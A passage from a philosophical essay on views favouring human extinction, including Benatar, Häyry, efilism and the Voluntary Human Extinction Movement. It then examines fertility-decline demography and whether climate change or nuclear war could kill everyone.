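Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, thinks it gets worse with each death. These pro-extinctionists disagree with the others only once the last person dies. A pro-extinctionist can therefore hope that no catastrophe happens and that, if one does, as few people as possible die.

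People can also think extinction would be better than survival without thinking it would be good. Knutsson (2022), who defends people with such views, means those who think extinction would be less bad than survival, not those who long for it or would be glad to see it.

People who wish for extinction don't always want to hasten it. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, hoped for the end of all life in the universe. Since nobody knew how to achieve that, he urged people to keep advancing science and civilisation until somebody did.

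### Benatar on dying and killing

David Benatar's 2006 book made antinatalism, the view that it is wrong or bad to bring new people or sentient beings into existence, a subject of serious debate. His main argument is that pain and pleasure are asymmetric. If a person exists, their pains are bad and their pleasures are good. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if humans and other sentient species died out, preferably sooner rather than later.

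Benatar argues that people who are never born are not worse off for missing life's pleasures. Unlike negative utilitarians, he does not deny that the pleasures of existing people matter, so Smart's ruler cannot use his argument to defend killing people who are already alive.

Benatar makes the same separation between two ways a species might end. In a dying extinction, the existing members live out their lives and no new ones are born, while in a killing extinction somebody kills them. Benatar accepts only the first, because a being that already exists can have an interest in continuing to exist. His view of abortion also depends on whether there is such an interest. Until a fetus becomes sentient, at around 28 to 30 weeks by his estimate, he thinks abortion is morally required, though the law should not require it. After that point, he thinks the fetus has at least a rudimentary interest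 in living, which anyone who wants to end its life has to weigh.

A dying extinction would cause suffering, because the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to support them. Benatar allows that a few more births might be justified to make their lives less miserable. He calls this kind of gradual decline phased extinction.

### Which beings, and by what means?

Other antinatalists and extinctionists disagree with Benatar about which beings should disappear, and sometimes about the use of force:

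| Position | Which beings should cease to exist | Is force allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Benatar | Ideally all sentient beings | No killing |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Humans, and the animals they have domesticated | Not against people |
| Patricia MacCormack | Humans, and the animals they farm | Not against people, but she would sterilise farmed animals |
| Matti Häyry | Humans and farmed animals, but not wild ones | No coercion or manipulation of people |
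| Efilism | All sentient life | Often yes |

Les Knight founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement for the sake of the environment, and expects the rest of nature to flourish once humans are gone. MacCormack, a continental philosopher, has a similar hope. She rejects having children and demands that people stop using animals altogether, a position she calls ahumanism.

Häyry, a Finnish philosopher, comes closest to negative utilitarianism, but he changes the theory so that Smart's objection no longer applies. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), he recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and holds that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first. To decide whether anyone has a duty, he asks whether something frustrates a basic need, whether those affected accept it, and whether they can deal with it themselves. If they need help, but helping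 them would frustrate the same needs in others, the theory gives no final answer and he brings in other considerations.

Häyry applies this to a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish at once. Human survival causes suffering and frustration, but humanity can accept that. As long as it does, nobody has a duty to end humanity, and the person at the button has no say. If everyone decided to die out instead, they could do so without outside help. Häyry thinks this would be rational but not a duty.

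Häyry's argument is doubtful where he treats humanity as a single agent that accepts its own suffering, because many of those who will suffer haven't been born and haven't accepted anything. He relies on that fact himself when he argues that people have a strong but not final duty not to have children, because the children will have needs that life frustrates. If he reasoned the same way about the button, the theory would leave open whether to press it instead of ruling it out. Respect for the people alive now would probably still rule out pressing it, but he would have to argue for that separately.

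Häyry has also admitted that he would probably press such a button if it existed. He adds that nobody should act on the thought experiment, because any real attempt would go wrong and cause needless suffering.

Efilism is a form of antinatalism whose supporters want all sentient life to end, not only human life. The name is "life" spelt backwards with "ism" added, and the movement grew out of videos by a YouTuber known as Inmendham. It has no official creed, but many efilists favour something like the Big Red Button, an idea Smart thought absurd enough to refute a theory that implied it.

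### Can extinctionists avoid force?

MacCormack, Knight and Benatar all call the efilists' ambition to end animal life "hubris". Benatar points out that humans have a poor record of reducing suffering. But people who favour only human extinction still have to decide what should happen to animals. In a 2020 interview, MacCormack said that people should sterilise all the animals they now exploit for meat and milk. Knight would phase out domesticated animals, including pets, because they would fare badly without us.

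These proposals are voluntary only for humans. Häyry concedes that farmed animals would not choose to stop breeding, but replies that they don't choose to breed now either. This is a good answer if people simply stop breeding animals, because farmers already control when most of them reproduce. It is a weaker answer for sterilisation, which is done to a living animal that may well resist, though sterilising an animal is still very different from killing it.

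Wild animals are a harder case, because what antinatalism implies for them depends on how Benatar defines it. In 2024 he defined it as the view that it is morally wrong to bring sentient beings into existence. Wild animals can't do wrong, so this definition usually doesn't apply to their breeding. But Benatar has also considered a definition on which coming into existence has negative value. That would give humans some reason to prevent wild animals from breeding, although other considerations might outweigh it. An antinatalist who accepts the second definition is closer to efilism, since humans can persuade one another not to have children but would have to impose that choice on animals.

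Häyry devised a thought experiment to find out whether an antinatalist might also accept killing. In it, you are the last human alive, and you are dying. Your companion is Marzipan, a healthy guinea pig who is the last of her kind. Without you, her life will be quite miserable. You could end her life painlessly before you die, and the question is whether you should.

The story leaves out almost everything that normally complicates the question. Nobody will mourn Marzipan, she will have no offspring, and her death will set no example. A strict negative utilitarian would have to kill her, for the same reason that Smart's ruler would have to use the weapon. Häyry expected Benatar to allow the killing too, given his views on early abortion.

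Benatar objected. He said it would be right to put Marzipan down if she were suffering unspeakably now, but that the case is harder because she would live normally for a significant time before the suffering began. He also denied that the dilemma had anything distinctively to do with antinatalism.

He seems right about that. Even if coming into existence has negative value, killing Marzipan would not undo it. To justify killing her, one needs a further claim about the rest of her life, such as that its suffering matters more than her interest in living it. Antinatalism does not include that claim, and Benatar gives her interest real weight. An antinatalist who cares about every sentient being can therefore still refuse to kill. Someone who cares only about the amount of suffering has reason to refuse only if killing would lead to more of it.

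### What may such a person do?

Most people who think extinction would be less bad than survival will never be in a position to cause it, but they vote, publish, give advice and hold jobs. In a 2022 paper, Knutsson defends their freedom to do these things even when doing so has some bearing on extinction, but the defence does not extend to sabotage or forced sterilisation.

Knutsson starts with acts that almost everyone thinks are permissible, such as writing a book, serving on an expert board or working in research, and finds no convincing reason why they would become wrong when done by someone with this view of extinction. An opinion is not extremist just because few people hold it, and working in government is not infiltration if the person hides nothing. Knutsson claims only that more dubious practices, such as some kinds of lobbying, are permissible for these people if they are permissible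 for others.

The view can still affect what they recommend. Someone who wants above all to prevent extinction might hesitate to help a country under attack, for fear of escalating the conflict. Someone who gave less weight to the absence of future generations might be more willing to help. Knutsson makes a similar point about new biotechnology that could cure disease but carries a small risk of disaster. Reasonable people already disagree about such trade-offs, and a person can take either side without wanting anyone to die.

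The argument is more awkward when someone's job is to prevent extinction. Knutsson grants that an astronomer employed to watch for asteroids may not be morally permitted to let one hit the Earth, but thinks it would be fine for someone who regards extinction as the lesser evil to take the job and do it properly.

### How this differs from aversion to risk

Like Pettigrew's argument from risk, these views can favour extinction even if humanity's future will probably be happy. Pettigrew's cautious person still wants the happy future but discounts the chance of getting it, whereas a strict negative utilitarian gives that future no weight.

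In the earlier invented gamble, survival brought a 20 per cent chance of misery (−100) and a 50 per cent chance of happiness (+100), so it was worth +30 to a risk-neutral person. If happiness counts for nothing, survival is worth −20 to a risk-neutral person and −36 to someone with the risk function *p*². Extinction, at 0, ranks higher in both cases, and would still rank higher if the chance of happiness were 99 per cent and the chance of misery 1 per cent.

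Weak negative utilitarians are in between. In this gamble, they favour extinction only if they count suffering more than two and a half times as much as happiness. On Pettigrew's own figures, where a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, they would have to count suffering about a hundred times as much.

Pettigrew, Benatar and Häyry also differ on what people may do if extinction would be better. Pettigrew's consequentialist argument contains no separate rule against killing. Benatar accepts such a rule because of the interests of people who already exist, and Häyry accepts one because of their autonomy. Both could therefore agree that a violent attempt to cause extinction would reduce suffering and still reject it.

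A strict negative utilitarian has no such limit, but must consider what happens if an attempt fails. On this view, no later happiness can make up for the harm the attempt causes or for any extra suffering among the survivors and their descendants. Even the strictest negative utilitarian therefore has a reason to prefer the route that Benatar, Knight and Häyry recommend, in which people stop having children.

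## Could humanity die out by choice?

If campaigners could persuade everyone to stop having children, they would be a real counterpart to Pettigrew's Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objection would also be much weaker, because a failed campaign against having children would not ruin the climate or devastate cities. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that people would stop, partly because of claims about reproduction that demographers have studied in detail.

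### Full compliance and no accidents

In an interview with Eugene Weekly (2008), Knight rated his movement's chances as "slim and none". He said most of the people he had talked to at a conference liked the idea in principle but realised that seven billion people were unlikely to agree to it. Governments were also encouraging people to have children through tax credits and other rewards.

Knight's condition of full compliance, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh cite, matters much more than his condition that there be no accidents. A population keeps its size if women have about 2.1 children each on average (replacement fertility). Suppose everyone tried to avoid having children, but one woman in ten had a child by accident. Each generation would be one twenty-first the size of the one before, and the population would fall from 8.2 billion to fewer than 1,000 in about five generations. Accidents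 on that scale would only delay extinction, provided the children born by accident also tried not to have children.

Higher birth rates make the decline much slower. With generations of 30 years, and the same birth rate for everyone, the arithmetic gives:

| Children per woman | Generations until fewer than 1,000 people remain | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 103 | 3,100 |
| 1.4 | 39 | 1,200 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 460 |
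| 0.1 | 5 | 160 |

South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was 0.75 children per woman, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. If the whole world dropped to that rate now and stayed there, humanity would still last for centuries.

### What happens if 1 per cent refuse

Differences in birth rates matter more as time passes. Brian Tomasik thinks the biological drive to reproduce is too strong for ethical arguments to overcome in most people. He argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that even if 99 per cent of people became antinatalists, the other 1 per cent would go on reproducing and pass on their genes and outlook.

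In Tomasik's example, 82 million people would be left to continue the species. If they averaged three children per woman and their descendants did the same, the population would exceed eight billion again after about 13 generations, or 390 years.

The majority might instead have small families, as people in many rich countries already do. Suppose 99 per cent of people average 1.4 children per woman, the other 1 per cent average three, and all children follow their parents' pattern. The majority then shrinks by a third in each generation while the minority grows by 43 per cent. As percentages of today's population, the two groups develop like this:

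| Generations from now | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 25 | 27 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 103 | 104 |

The minority overtakes the majority after about six generations, or 180 years. The total population is lowest at around the same time, at about 17 per cent of today's level, or 1.4 billion people. It would fall steeply for more than a century, and during that time the group that later reverses the decline would be easy to overlook.

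Starting with a smaller minority delays the recovery without preventing it. If only one person in a million, or about 8,200 people, belonged to the high-fertility group, humanity would shrink to about 11 million after 18 generations and then start growing again. This is why Knight needs full or very nearly full compliance.

An evolutionary psychologist made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment on a paper by Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick. If any inherited traits incline people towards antinatalism, people who act on it remove those traits from the population. Antinatalism could therefore cause extinction only if it spread so fast that every family line ended within a few generations. Otherwise, all future people would descend from the remaining lines and be even harder to persuade.

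### Do children copy their parents' family size?

The model assumes that every child of the minority also grows up to have a large family. In reality, they often don't, and the result depends heavily on how many do.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, worked out the condition for a model with two groups. Let *F* be the number of daughters that an average woman in the high-fertility group has, and let *p* be the probability that a child raised in the group keeps its pattern. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

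*p* × *F* < 1.

Three children per woman, with replacement at 2.1, makes *F* about 1.43. The minority therefore grows only if it keeps more than 70 per cent of its children. If the rest adopt the majority's pattern, the model gives very different futures:

| Children who keep the minority's pattern | What happens to the world's population |
|---|---|
| 100% | Bottoms out at 17% of today's level after 6 generations, then recovers |
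| 80% | Bottoms out at 8% after 10 generations, and takes 31 to return to today's level |
| 70% | Settles at about 2%, or 190 million people |
| 60% | Declines to fewer than 1,000 people after about 82 generations |

Even if the high-fertility group kept only 60 per cent of its children, the population would eventually grow, provided more than one in six of the majority's children joined the group.

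Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which children can leave either of two groups for the other. Women in one group average 1.2 daughters and keep 80 per cent of their children in the group, while women in the other average 0.33 and keep 75 per cent. Mothers with large families tend to have daughters with large families, yet the total population declines. By the paper's equations, it loses only about 1.3 per cent per generation in the long run, so it would take some 1,600 years to halve. The example proves that inherited family size doesn't guarantee growth, but the population would grow if the larger-family group kept slightly more of its children.

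Surveys suggest that people from larger families tend to have slightly more children. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, Murphy (2013) compared the number of siblings and the number of children of people aged 40 and over, using data from 46 populations in 28 countries. The median correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each extra sibling was associated with about 4 per cent more children, or about 3 per cent after Murphy adjusted for education and, in one set of surveys, religious attendance.

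By that measure, a person from a family of five would have only about 12 per cent more children than a person from a family of two, which is far from copying their parents. The link may also be weakening in some places. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, which covers about a century of French data, found that it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Murphy, however, found no sign of weakening across developed countries.

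Genes could still raise birth rates over time. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, point out that more children grow up in large families than in small ones, because large families contain more children. In one Danish cohort, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8 per cent of the group but had 15.1 per cent of the births. If children from large families inherit even part of their parents' tendency to have many children, average fertility rises.

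In most twin and family studies of modern populations, genes account for between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation in family size. Collins and Page put a figure of 30 per cent into the United Nations' forecasting model, replacing its assumption that low fertility settles around a long-run average. This raised the median forecast for fertility at the end of this century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the forecast for population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion.

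Fertility changes in each generation by its heritability multiplied by the difference between the average family size that children grow up in and the average number of children per woman. Collins and Page assume a random spread of family sizes for which this difference is exactly one child at any fertility level. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, and a country with 1.4 children per woman would reach replacement in about 70 years.

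As Arenberg and colleagues object, this implies that birth rates in developed countries should have been rising for decades, and they haven't been. Murphy's survey results also point to a slower recovery. Each extra sibling is associated with only about 0.08 more children, and with that figure in place of 0.3 in the equation, the birth rate would take more than 250 years to rise from 1.4 to 2.1. Cultural changes could easily cancel out such a small effect.

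National averages allow for exceptions. A community whose women averaged six children would grow even if only a little over a third of those children stayed. Murphy reports correlations of 0.23 and 0.31 between the family sizes of parents and their children among the Hutterites, a close-knit religious group who traditionally didn't limit births. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups that have enough children and keep enough of them may yet arise. Ruling out a recovery would require showing that no such group will exist anywhere while the decline lasts.

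### Decline without a decision

Populations can shrink without anybody wanting humanity to end. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that average birth rates have fallen from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two, and that two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below two. *Childless or Child-fewer?* (2025), an earlier working paper by the same two economists, distinguishes between more people having no children and parents having fewer. Both have contributed to the decline. People can therefore go on wanting children, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say they do, while having too few to replace themselves.

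Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility is probably already below replacement. They separated a trend common to 236 countries from the trends specific to each country. The country-specific trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them are downward. They suspect that modern life is responsible, because it makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

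The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gave an 80 per cent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Its central forecast is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). The think tank AEI attributes part of the difference to the United Nations' assumption that birth rates will rebound in countries whose populations have already peaked.

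There is little evidence for such a rebound. Annual birth rates can fall and recover when people postpone having children, so Geruso and Spears look at how many children women have had by the end of their reproductive years. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, count 27 countries where the average fell below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950. The average has not returned to two in any of them.

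The groups that might reverse the decline are having fewer children too. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries and found falling birth rates in 46. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in towns or the countryside, and found a clear decline in every group. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, family size fell by about a fifth in both groups. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8 children per woman. If they are right, the high-fertility minority in the model would shrink too, even if all its children stayed in the group.

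History offers some support for this view. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson finds it suspicious that nobody saw such a rebound during the many centuries when the ancient Greek and Roman empires declined.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues calculated that if the world settled at East Asia's present rate of 1.2 children per woman, the population would fall to one billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. At any of the low rates they consider, about four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. They also cite two other researchers who estimate a 90 per cent chance that fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

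These projections show what would happen at a given birth rate. They don't forecast that the rate will last, and the method was not designed for very small populations. Even if the population kept halving every 40 years after 2380, it would not drop below 1,000 until about 3140. The evidence that low birth rates persist covers only women born since 1950, so it spans a small fraction of that time. A recovery could also begin at any point in those centuries. In the projections, the population settles at about eight billion if fertility starts rising to replacement in 2125, and can settle as low as two billion if the rise starts in 2175.

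### Why shrinking is different from choosing to end

Unplanned decline and voluntary extinction can look alike for a long time. In the first issue of the movement's newsletter, *These Exit Times*, Knight (1991) listed signs that the volunteers were having an effect. The growth rate would stop rising and the population would later start to fall, but both can happen without any volunteers.

Low birth rates show that a society can fail to replace itself for decades, but not that anyone would keep this up on purpose until the last person died. A couple who stop at one child because housing is expensive have made no decision about humanity, and their daughter may have three if her circumstances are different. People who want humanity to end would have to keep refusing to have children as the population fell, even if there were plenty of houses and everyone around them wanted more children.

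Unplanned population decline is also too slow to count in Pettigrew's version of the choice, where extinction means dying out within a century. Billions of people would still be alive by then, and humanity's long-term future could be happy, middling or miserable.

Population decline could still make extinction from other causes more likely. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) worry that humanity could become so small that a disaster could wipe it out, even if a larger population would have survived. They offer this to longtermists as a reason to care about birth rates. Extinction would again depend on a violent or accidental disaster, which some people might survive, even if someone who favours extinction might see the smaller population as an opportunity.

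### The last generation

Knight describes the end of humanity as a gradual improvement. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he predicts that there would soon be no small children dying horribly and, after 21 years, no juvenile delinquency. There would be enough food, wars would stop, and the last humans could "enjoy their final sunsets peacefully". Some of this would follow automatically, since there would be no children to suffer. But the hardest years would come at the end, after the early benefits.

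Benatar concedes that the last people would grow old without anyone younger to support them. Supporting older people could be hard even if births never stopped completely. In 2019 Japan had the world's highest proportion of older people, with about one person aged 65 or over for every two of working age. Spears, Vyas and colleagues calculate that if the whole world settled at 1.2 children per woman, there would be three older people for every two of working age. Longer working lives and better training would help, but the researchers note that some kinds of personal care may have no good substitute.

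A complete halt to births would be much harsher. Twenty years after the last birth, nobody new would be starting work. After 65 years, everyone would have reached the usual retirement age in rich countries. The youngest would still have to look after the oldest, produce food and keep hospitals and power stations running.

People would see the shortage of workers coming while some of them could still have children. The last women born would remain fertile until about four decades after births stopped, and the shortage would become more obvious over that time. Some would presumably have a baby because they wanted company or help, or because they had never agreed with the plan. Benatar's phased extinction allows for a few such births to soften the decline. But each new generation would face the same problem in old age, and would have the same reason to have children.

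Governments might not leave the decision to individuals. They already spend heavily to raise birth rates that are merely low. Aris reports that Singapore has committed close to 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87. The title of Penn Today's *‘Marry or be fired’ and other global efforts to boost fertility* suggests that some pressure is cruder. Geruso and Spears find that policies to encourage births can change annual figures substantially but have little effect on how many children women have over their lives. If money did not work, a government facing the end of its population could be tempted to use force.

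The majority could also use force. If nearly everyone had agreed to stop having children and a few had not, the majority could bring about extinction only by preventing the others from having children. Spears, Vyas and colleagues note that past policies to limit population growth often did considerable harm and achieved little. A campaign that used force would no longer be voluntary, and Knight, Benatar and Häyry could not support it.

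None of this would necessarily lead to a long, miserable future. But a state with the power to force people to have children, or forbid them to, would be a step towards permanent totalitarianism, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh list among the things that could make the future miserable.

### Who would be left to care about suffering?

A campaign that persuaded only some people could also affect what later generations care about. Tomasik holds a suffering-focused view of ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering. He supports the antinatalist movement on the whole because it takes extreme suffering seriously. But he worries that the people most likely to give up having children are those who care most about suffering, and that their children would probably have cared more than average too, because of both genes and upbringing.

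Tomasik is mainly concerned with the far future. If humans, their descendants or their machines spread beyond Earth, they could create far more suffering than this planet has ever contained, and how much would depend on how humane they were. He thinks this matters much more than the number of people born in the next few centuries. He therefore finds it plausible that antinatalists would reduce long-run suffering, and even the total number of births, by having children. He makes an exception for people who work hard to reduce suffering, because the time and money they would spend on parenthood probably do more good in that work.

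Nobody has measured the effect, but an invented example gives a sense of its size. Suppose one adult in ten cares deeply about suffering. Their children have a 30 per cent chance of doing the same, and other people's children have a chance of just under 8 per cent, so the proportion stays at one in ten. If the concerned adults in every generation had no children, the proportion would drop to just under 8 per cent in the next generation and stay there, because other people's children would keep becoming concerned at the same rate. The proportion would keep falling only if concern depended strongly on genes, or if children needed to meet concerned adults to develop it.

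A loss of that size could still matter to the argument about hastening extinction. A voluntary campaign does much less damage than a war, but its chance of success is also tiny. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, it would raise the overall risk of a long, miserable future if it made that future more than about one part in a million more likely in the case where humanity survived. Making the population slightly less compassionate might be enough to do that. But the campaign might also persuade many people who still have children to take suffering more seriously, which could easily outweigh the loss.

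If children inherit their parents' attitudes only weakly, the selection worry is less serious, because children whose parents cared little about suffering could still learn to care. The population could also keep declining more easily, because children from large families could grow up to want small ones. If children closely resemble their parents, the 1 per cent who refuse to stop having children will repopulate the world, and fewer of their descendants will share the concern for suffering that led others to stop.

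## Would a climate catastrophe or a war with modern weapons kill everyone?

If people keep having children, only a disaster could end humanity within a century. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive today would still leave 820,000 survivors, whose descendants might live on for a very long time. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's argument depends on cases like this. How common they would be depends on how much harder it is to kill everyone than to kill most people.

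### Three layers of defence

Most harmful processes pose almost no risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain this by three layers of defence. The first is prevention, which stops disasters from starting because people generally avoid doing things that hurt them and discourage others from doing them. The second is response, in which people notice a disaster and try to contain it before it does damage worldwide. The third is resilience, which can help some people survive if the first two fail, because people live all over the planet, some have no outside contact for months at a time, and some have several years' worth of food stored.

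A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through every layer, so the probability of extinction is a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Here *c* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the probability that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of a global catastrophe that humanity survives is *c* × *g* × (1 − *e*).

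The argument about misery depends mainly on *e*, which replaces the attempt's chance of success in the earlier calculation. If *e* is 50 per cent, the survivors' risk of a long, miserable future could almost double without raising the overall risk.

A catastrophe can also lead to extinction without killing everyone at once. It might damage the environment so badly that survivors cannot grow food for many years, or destroy some ability that humanity needs in the long run. In one of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples, people survive a nuclear war but never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided kills them. Dying out this way might take hundreds or thousands of years, which is too slow to count as extinction in Pettigrew's model, and many generations would live through the decline.

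### Extreme warming

The planet has warmed by 1.3 °C since pre-industrial times, and scientists now regard passing 1.5 °C as inevitable, according to nuclear-news' *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn* (2026). How hot it eventually gets depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts its likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that this narrower range made the most catastrophic warming look less likely, in *Extinction of the human species*, a Cambridge review of possible causes.

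Nobody has ruled out some extreme warming scenarios. In a 2019 model by Schneider and colleagues, a common type of low cloud broke up when carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, which added another 8 °C of warming. That concentration is more than four times the pre-industrial level of about 280. It would bring roughly 5.5 to 9 °C of warming by the panel's likely range, even if the clouds stayed intact. The modellers stress how uncertain the result is.

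Even so, there is little evidence that heat alone would kill everyone. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people would look for new places to live, even if they had to move to the poles. ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds no plausible direct link from pollution, soil erosion or deforestation to extinction, though all could leave civilisation less able to cope with other shocks.

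Indirect harm is harder to assess. Severe warming would bring more droughts, floods, famines and disease, and hungry countries might go to war or collapse. The astronomer Martin Rees has pointed out that a disaster that cut off power and food could quickly make cities uninhabitable. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst outcomes of climate change, including extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored", partly because warming could make other global threats worse. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* also describes climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction as dangers that make one another worse.

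This is a good reason to study the worst outcomes, but it doesn't show that they are likely. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks even Ord's estimate of extinction from climate change is too high. Other critics worry that a focus on extinction may draw attention away from people whom climate change is already harming, especially marginalised and Indigenous peoples. Governments could also use such high stakes to justify authoritarian measures or pre-emptive attacks, a danger Kemp himself has written about with Carla Zoe Cremer.

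Kemp's concern about interacting threats also matters for the argument about misery. Famine, war and state failure would make extinction somewhat more likely, but each would usually leave many survivors. Someone who tried to cause extinction by warming the planet would therefore be relying on the outcome with the least evidence, while making several others more likely.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

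The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from research on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail and people starve far from the fighting. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, and that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion, about three-fifths.

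Other scientists expect much less cooling. In a 2019 study, Reisner and colleagues predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted them. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgment, because severe effects would make a first strike dangerous for the attacker too. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a model carefully, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real.

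A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). By Ross's account, the committee found broad agreement that the planet would cool substantially if a large amount of smoke reached the upper atmosphere, but disagreement about whether that much would get there. The committee did no modelling of its own. The report explains that every step from the first explosion to the effects on society adds uncertainty to the final result. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

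Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range "from none to Earth's population", according to the announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026). The lecturer, Brian Toon, is an atmospheric scientist who expects severe effects. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times as many, but those deaths are much harder to predict.

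Toon's upper figure comes close to extinction, but most researchers who have considered the question expect survivors. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) classes nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk, not an existential one. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads were launched. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, around three billion people survive.

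Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also mention biological weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nobody can give a robust probability that these weapons would cause extinction, and that extinction would be most plausible if other disasters struck as well.

### Who would survive?

A larger share of people would probably survive in some places than in others. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents to find which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, pandemics and long power failures. Isolated islands do well, as do places that grow their own food, have good governments and do not depend on a single centre. Australia appeared resilient in the widest range of scenarios.

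Jehn and colleagues found nowhere that would be safe from everything, and even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. Some of the advantages conflict. Isolation may protect an island from a disaster elsewhere, but it could also leave it without spare parts or medicines. The results also depend partly on how often a country appears in the literature or matches a listed advantage, so the researchers present the countries as illustrations, not a definitive ranking.

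Humanity would go extinct only if every one of these places failed. That might happen if several disasters struck close together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear war could cause food prices to soar and water and power systems to collapse far beyond the blast zones, overwhelming governments. A second catastrophe soon afterwards might kill people who could have survived either one alone. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

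### What forecasters expect

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked experts on global catastrophic risk how likely various disasters were before 2100. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) reproduces some of the median answers. For nuclear wars, they were 30 per cent for more than a million deaths, 10 per cent for more than a billion, and 1 per cent for extinction. These figures fit the three layers of defence if a million deaths count as a catastrophe and a billion as a global one. Then *c* is 30 per cent, *g* is a third and *e* is a tenth, so a nuclear war that killed more than a billion people would be nine times as likely to leave survivors as to leave none.

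The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent, and they attributed most of that risk to emerging or future technologies. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and a larger exercise has since covered similar questions.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages over four months. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others to forecast better. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't.

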